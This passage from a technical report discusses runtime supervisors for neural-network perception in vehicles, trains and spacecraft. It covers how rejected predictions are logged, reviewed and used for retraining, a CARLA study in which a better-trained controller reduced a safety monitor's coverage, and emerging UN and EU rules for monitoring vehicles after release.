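The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that funded the traffic-sign study and ran from October 2022 to September 2025. The project developed safety patterns, which are standard ways to arrange a neural network and the software around it. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's research website CORDIS, distinguishes three roles for the network. It can provide extra safety-related information, intervene in safety management, or carry out the safety function itself.

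The project's supervisors seem to have been mostly reliability models and fault detectors rather than surrogates. CORDIS lists methods for detecting input unlike the training data, models that aren't trustworthy even on familiar input, and images with too little information, for example because objects overlap. None of these methods produces a second perception result to compare with the network's.

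The car demonstrator ran in CARLA. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), one component detects lanes and objects, and another monitors the quality of that perception and looks for anomalies. A third uses fixed rules to combine information, give collision warnings and decide when to brake. It is simple enough to analyse, but the description doesn't mention it having any obstacle detection of its own.

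In the space demonstrator, a neural network estimated a satellite's position and orientation from camera images as a spacecraft approached it. AIKO, the company that led this work, writes in *SAFEXPLAIN* that the system followed "Safety Pattern 2", which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. In a live demonstration, the team introduced sensor noise, delayed frames and disturbances to the model, and the diagnostics detected all of them. AIKO gives no false-alarm rate, and the team chose the faults itself, so this is weak evidence that the diagnostics would detect unexpected errors. The redundancy might have included a second estimate of the satellite's position, but AIKO doesn't describe one.

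The plan for the rail demonstrator was closer to vehicle supervision. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a system to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors. Its safety function includes both neural networks and conventional safety software. By July 2025, insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) described a different purpose for the rail version of the project's small-scale demonstration, which was to help find anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released the software in October, with building blocks for supervision, diagnostics and safety control. Other developers can try these on what it calls "toy" examples from all three industries.

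## How rejected cases enter the next development cycle

Developers can use rejected predictions to improve the next version of the system. They first have to find out which model was wrong, because that determines what they change. The supervisor collects many such cases, but only those where the two models disagreed, so it misses errors that both models make.

### What the car records

The city car in the first example braked for a lidar obstacle 22 metres ahead that was missing from the camera network's list. To explain that event later, developers need a record with four parts:

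- the sensor data from several seconds before and after the rejection
- the outputs of both models, the disagreement score and the threshold
- the version numbers of both models, the comparison software and the sensor calibration
- the car's reaction, any action by the driver, and how the situation ended

The car can save the seconds before a rejection only if it always keeps the latest sensor data in memory. Ten seconds of uncompressed video from one two-megapixel camera at 30 frames per second take up about 1.8 gigabytes, so the car can't keep much more.

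With the version numbers, developers can rerun the stored frames through the same software. If the result differs from the one in the car, the cause was probably timing or hardware. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar archive planned at Siemens for driverless trains. It would hold the model parameters, the training and test data, and the evidence from every stage of development, so that an auditor could trace how a version was produced.

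Reviewing every rejection by hand takes too long. In the million-frame example with 30% overlap, the supervisor rejects 30,800 frames in about 28 hours of driving. If a disagreement lasts ten frames on average, those frames make up about 3,100 events, which would take a reviewer 51 hours at one minute each. Software therefore has to rank the events first, for example by putting those with hard braking at the top. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the rest to find out what the software gets wrong.

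### Sorting the cases

| Finding | Example | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Main model wrong | It missed a child in a dark coat | New training data and a new test case |
| Surrogate wrong | It reported a cloud of steam as an obstacle | A better noise filter or a different threshold |
| Both defensible | One model reports a couple walking arm in arm as one obstacle, the other as two | A different matching rule or a clearer requirement |
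| Sensor fault | Dirt on the lidar window | Cleaning, repair or a new diagnostic check |
| Outside the operational design domain | A flooded street | Better detection of the domain's limits |

It makes sense to check for a sensor fault first, because an error caused by a bad image isn't the model's fault. The reviewer then checks whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and finally which model was wrong. If both were wrong, for example because one classified a red light as green and the other as amber, the case belongs in both of the first two rows.

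The reviewer should label the whole frame, including objects that neither model reported. If both models missed a child standing behind another child, labeling the whole frame is one of the few chances to find that shared error in the rejected data. Hiding the models' boxes until the reviewer has drawn their own also helps, since people easily accept a box that is already there.

A confirmed error of the main model can become training data or a test case, but the same recording shouldn't be used for both. A five-second recording of the child at ten frames a second contains 50 nearly identical images. If 45 go into training and five into the test, the new version will probably pass without learning much about children in dark coats. Developers avoid this by assigning each drive entirely to training or to testing. They can also rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary the coat, the light and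 the distance, which tests the weakness more broadly than one recording does.

Some cases can't be fixed with more training data alone. Uber's software in the Tempe crash didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so its developers first needed to add a requirement that it do so. In other cases, the quickest remedy is to narrow the operating domain. If most of the rejections on unlit roads turn out to be real misses, the developers can exclude those roads until a later version handles them, provided the car can detect when it is on one.

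### Choosing images by disagreement

Collecting images on which models disagree is an established form of active learning, in which developers use the current model to decide which unlabelled images people should label next. The aim is for each label to improve the model more than it would if the images were chosen at random.

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe the system that NVIDIA built for its driving software. It runs several separately trained detectors on each image. For every position in the image, each detector gives a probability p that an object of a certain class is centred there. The disagreement is

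H(average p) − average of H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty and is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5. If six detectors all give 50% for a pedestrian, both terms are 1 and the disagreement is 0, because the detectors are equally unsure. If three give 95% and three give 5%, the average p is still 50%, but each detector is fairly certain and its own H is only 0.29. The disagreement is then 0.71. In the version that the researchers preferred, the highest value anywhere in the image becomes the image's score.

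One experiment selected training images from a collection of about 850,000 labelled images, starting with a random 100,000 and adding 200,000 per round. After the first round, the detector trained on chosen images scored 70.9 on weighted mean average precision, compared with 67.7 for one trained on random images and 69.0 for one trained on the entire collection. Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning*, had already found that a well-chosen subset can produce a more accurate network than all the data. The likely reason is that the full collection contains so many ordinary cars that the rare objects have little influence on training.

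By the third round, when the system had used 700,000 images and had few left to choose from, its advantage had shrunk to 0.3 points (69.5 against 69.2). The advantage returned when the researchers let the system reuse images, and the score reached 73.2 with only 402,000 different images. The score for bicycles was 65.3, compared with 56.5 for random selection, while the score for cars was slightly lower (91.9 against 92.3).

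Neighbouring video frames are a problem here too, because when one scores high, so does the next. In a test that added only 10,000 images, choosing the highest-scoring ones gave a result of 70.4, against 69.7 for random images. The best method that also selected for variety reached 71.3. This suggests taking one or two frames from each disagreement in a supervisor's log instead of every frame.

Haussmann and colleagues then tested the method on 2 million unlabelled night images from cars on the road. Eight detectors scored the images, and the system picked the 19,000 most informative about people and bicycles. Experts picked another 19,000 by hand. The researchers set aside a tenth of each selection for testing and trained on the rest. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the original detector.

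| | Test images from both selections | Test images chosen by people only |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, chosen by people | +1.36 | +2.28 |
| Bicycles, chosen by disagreement | +5.94 | +3.18 |
| People, chosen by experts | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| People, chosen by disagreement | +3.28 | +1.35 |

The paper's headline claim of up to four times the improvement comes from the first column. Half of those test images came from the same selection method as the training images, which gives the method an advantage. The second column uses images that experts chose, which favours the experts. On those images, the method was still better for bicycles but practically equal for people. A random sample of night images would have been a fairer test of both.

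On the original test set, the new detectors performed about the same as the old one, so a developer who had looked only at that set would have seen no benefit from the 19,000 new labels. The researchers concluded that the set doesn't cover all real conditions.

NVIDIA selected images from storage after the drives, using a committee of large networks instead of a simple surrogate. This method has the same weakness as a runtime supervisor. If all eight detectors classify a dark patch as a shadow with high confidence, their disagreement is zero and the image stays unlabelled, even if the patch is a cyclist.

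### Retraining on caught errors

In the million-frame example with 30% overlap, the supervisor catches 1,400 of the main model's 2,000 errors and accepts the other 600. The developers label the 1,400 and retrain the main model without changing the surrogate. Retraining removes 1,200 of the 1,400 errors.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Main model errors | 2,000 | 800 |
| Caught by the supervisor | 1,400 | 200 |
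| Shared errors accepted | 600 | 600 |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 25% |
| False rejections | 29,400 | 29,400 |
| Acceptance rate | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Residual error rate | 0.062% | 0.062% |

Retraining cut the main model's errors by 60%, but the vehicle acts on as many wrong predictions as before because the supervisor was already rejecting the errors that retraining removed. Retraining does give the vehicle 1,200 more correct predictions to use, so it needs the fallback slightly less often.

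The 600 remained because the car never stored those frames for labelling, which is a form of selection bias. Another round of the same process is less efficient, because only one rejection in 148 is now a real error of the main model, compared with one in 22 before retraining. Reviewers therefore have to look at nearly seven times as many cases to find each error.

A safety argument can go wrong here if the developers assume that the supervisor still misses 30% of errors. They will expect it to miss 240 of the new model's 800 errors, when it actually misses 600.

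The example's assumption that retraining fixes none of the shared errors is somewhat pessimistic. If the surrogate detected most of the children in dark coats but missed a few, the new training data will help the main model with all of them, including those the surrogate missed. Retraining does not help in this way with shared errors that resemble no logged case, for example if both models always overlook people sitting on the ground. It can also introduce new errors, some of which both models may share.

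### Finding errors that left no record

Storing and labelling random accepted frames can measure shared errors, as described earlier, but it finds too few of them for training. In the example, 10,000 such frames would contain only about six errors, so the training data has to come from another source.

A larger model running in a data centre can supply the training data, because it doesn't have to finish within milliseconds and can use later frames. A pedestrian who is barely visible at 60 metres is easy to recognise at 15, and the software can trace them back to the earlier images. Suppose this offline model recognises 400 of the 600 shared errors and wrongly disagrees with 0.5% of the correct predictions. It would flag about 5,240 of the accepted frames, and one in 13 would be a real error. Reviewers checking the flagged frames would find errors over 100 times as fast as in a random sample.

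The offline model can analyse only what the cars recorded. A camera recording six-megabyte frames at ten frames a second produces 216 gigabytes an hour without compression, so a company might record complete drives in a few test cars and short random clips in the rest. All three models would still miss the other 200 errors in the example. These could include errors involving people sitting on the ground if the offline model learned from the same labels.

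Driver interventions and incident reports provide evidence that doesn't depend on any of the models. If a driver brakes hard when the supervisor hasn't rejected anything, the recording is worth reviewing. Most such cases will have harmless explanations, such as a cautious driver, and some will be planning errors. Incident reports are more reliable but rare, and they arrive after someone has been in danger.

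Changes in the data are a weaker signal. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that operators often lack correct labels while a system is running, so they track shifts in its inputs or predictions instead of measuring its accuracy. A sudden rise in rejections on one type of road may well indicate new road markings or a dirty sensor. But in the retraining example, the acceptance rate changes by only 0.1 percentage points while the share of errors caught falls from 70% to 25%, so this kind of monitoring would miss the drop.

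### When a better controller made the vehicle less safe

The vehicle got no worse in the retraining example, but a 2022 simulation study by Francesco Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed that a vehicle can get worse. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA and saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. The network turned sensor data directly into driving commands. A separate safety monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used lidar and conventional software to track objects and braked if the car got too close to one.

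Each version drove 2,400 scenarios: 150 trips, each at four levels of traffic with four random variations per level. The lowest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled one or both numbers. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The researchers first recorded each trip without the monitor. If the trip ended in a crash, they replayed the same driving commands with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so that an early false alarm couldn't slow the car and prevent the crash by accident. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

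The first version crashed about once per kilometre, and the fifth was the safest when driving alone. The second version was the next safest at every traffic level. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
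| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. The extra training had mainly removed crashes that the monitor could prevent, and the remaining crashes were harder for it to prevent. Averaged over all traffic levels, the supervised car had 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 with C5. Applying the coverage measured with C2 to C5 would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

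Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in coverage. Each figure comes from at most 600 crashes, which gives a standard error of at least two percentage points, but coverage fell by 14 to 19 points. The increase in the crash rate is less certain at the lowest traffic level, where the rates of 0.120 and 0.125 are close enough that rounding could explain the difference.

The study provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because all five versions came from one course of training and even the best drove terribly. The researchers present their numbers as proof that the effect exists and don't claim that they apply to real cars. Training also helped overall, since the supervised car was safer with C5 than with C1, although it was safest with C2.

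The experiment also left out any harm the monitor might cause. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, or about one every 10 to 25 seconds at ten steps a second, though several alarms may belong to the same event. A real car couldn't brake that often, so its developers would have to make the monitor less sensitive, which would change the coverage again.

This monitor checked a driving network, but a perception supervisor could behave the same way. Suppose the retraining in the earlier example removed 1,200 caught errors but added 100 new shared ones. The main model would make 900 errors instead of 2,000, but 700 would pass the supervisor instead of 600.

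### How supervisors change during training

Supervisors that use the main model's output depend even more directly on its training. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They saved each network after every tenth pass through the training data and also kept its most accurate version, which gave 21 versions per network. They tested how well three supervisors could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones: other small photographs, house numbers and random noise. These supervisors aren't surrogates, because they don't classify the image a second time.

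The measure was the area under a curve that plots correct rejections against false ones. It equals the probability that the supervisor gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

For the photographs, the supervisors generally improved as the network became more accurate. The opposite happened in the driving study, but the results don't contradict each other. A better-trained network may be less confident about strange images, which helps a supervisor that uses its confidence. The controller's training gave the lidar monitor no such help and left it with a harder set of crashes.

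The improvement was uneven. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, the measure varied by up to 10 points for the photographs and 20 for the house numbers. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that two of the supervisors may need new settings whenever the network's weights change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the third supervisor has no settings and its results also varied.

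The variation has been attributed to small changes in the weights, but some of it probably comes from comparing different networks. Even the most accurate versions of the four networks ranged from 83.5% to 97.2% on the house numbers with the same supervisor. A comparison within a single network would be stronger evidence. Still, a developer can't assume that the supervisor works as well as before because accuracy hasn't changed. With one of the networks, VGG16, all three supervisors rated random noise as less suspicious than real photographs, and this was worse in the later, more accurate versions.

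### What has to be repeated at each release

| Part of the system | Work after a change to the main model |
|---|---|
| Imitation surrogate | Train it on the new outputs and analyse the result again |
| Independent surrogate | Keep it, but measure again which errors it catches |
| Reliability model | Record where the new main model is right and wrong, then retrain |
| Threshold | Set it again with newly labelled frames |
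| Shared errors | Estimate them again from random accepted frames |
| Test data | Check that none of it has entered training |

An imitation surrogate left over from the previous version falsely rejects some of the retrained main model's predictions. It learned some of the old model's errors, so it contradicts the new model where retraining has corrected them. Refitting the surrogate solves this, but it may also change the rules that engineers had already read and approved.

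A proof about an independent surrogate remains valid as long as the surrogate's code, the sensors and the conditions the proof assumes stay the same. This is an advantage of the lidar rule in Perception Simplex. But the proof covers only what the surrogate detects, so developers still have to measure which of the new main model's errors it doesn't cover.

These measurements need more labelled frames as the main model improves. Setting a conformal threshold from 199 errors took about 100,000 labelled frames when the main model was wrong 0.2% of the time. At 0.08%, the rate after retraining, it takes about 250,000. Estimating the overlap from 200 errors also takes about 2.5 times as many frames as before.

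Developers can save some of this work by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. If the surrogate and threshold haven't changed, a frame on which both versions give the same output has the same result as before. To find out whether more or fewer errors now pass, people need to label only the frames on which the versions differ. This measures only the change, so developers still need a reliable estimate for the old version to get the total. The method also assumes that the car will meet the same scenes, but a version that brakes later or drives faster will encounter situations that the old recordings don't contain.

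Rejected cases are useful for testing known weaknesses, but they are an unusual and changing sample, so an error rate measured on them does not measure the error rate in ordinary driving. Developers should therefore keep a separate random sample for release decisions. They should also replace it from time to time, because a fixed test set becomes less useful if they keep adjusting the system until it passes.

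Strigini, Bondavalli and Terrosi conclude that developers must assess the learned part and its supervisor together every time the learned part changes. They admit that this takes much more effort than the separate assessments many people recommend.

### Releases for driverless trains

According to Zeller and colleagues, operators normally update safety-critical train software only every few months or years because each new assessment takes a long time. A perception network will probably need changes more often, because it may behave unexpectedly in operation, its surroundings may change, or new laws may require new tests.

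Rejected cases can enter the next development cycle through a process called safe MLOps. MLOps joins the development of machine-learning software with its operation, so that experience from use quickly leads to new releases. Safe MLOps adds a formal assessment between development and operation. Researchers in the German project safe.trAIn designed it for a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on open track.

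A new version of the network goes through these tests:

1. The developers test the network alone on labelled data.
2. They combine it with the conventional software and test both in simulation.
3. They install everything on the train's computer with real sensors and test it again.
4. On a test track, the new version runs in shadow mode, in which it processes real data but doesn't control the train.
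5. If that goes well, it controls the train in further track tests.

Each stage adds evidence to the safety case, and independent assessors review the result before the train enters service. During operation, the train monitors for unfamiliar conditions and collects data about them for the next development cycle. It must respond safely to unforeseen situations, for example by stopping.

Shadow mode would suit a supervisor well because the developers could log every disagreement between the new network and the surrogate without stopping the train. But in shadow mode the network's decisions don't affect what the train does, so the last test is still necessary.

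The 2023 paper is an outline, and the researchers had not yet built the software for it or tried it in an industrial project. They also list unsolved problems that matter for a supervisor, including which measurements reveal unsafe behaviour during operation and how assessors can reuse earlier results when only part of a system has changed. Given the CARLA study, reusing an old figure for the monitor's coverage would be a mistake.

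### Monitoring duties for road vehicles

Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles after release. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted new rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system covering each vehicle's whole life. They must also continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform in real traffic, according to UN News (2026).

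The rules for countries with type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale, are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, to the participating countries on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation contains a similar framework for monitoring and reporting, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked for public comments on the draft global regulation to help form the US position, including on possible domestic rules.

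The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles specify which data from vehicles in use the manufacturer must report to the authorities, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission (2026) amended these rules in March.

The UN regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-related incidents and system failures, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. For a car with a supervisor, that data should include both models' outputs, so that an investigator can see whether the supervisor rejected the prediction before an accident. If it didn't, and both models had missed the same obstacle, the report would include a shared error missing from the car's ordinary log of rejections.

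The details are not yet settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists the templates for short-term and periodic reports and the guidance on safety indicators as finished. Work was continuing on examples of vehicles operating outside their design domain, and on how to turn what manufacturers learn from monitoring into test scenarios. A later guidance document that also covers monitoring after release was due to go before the UN forum at its session of 16 to 20 November 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).
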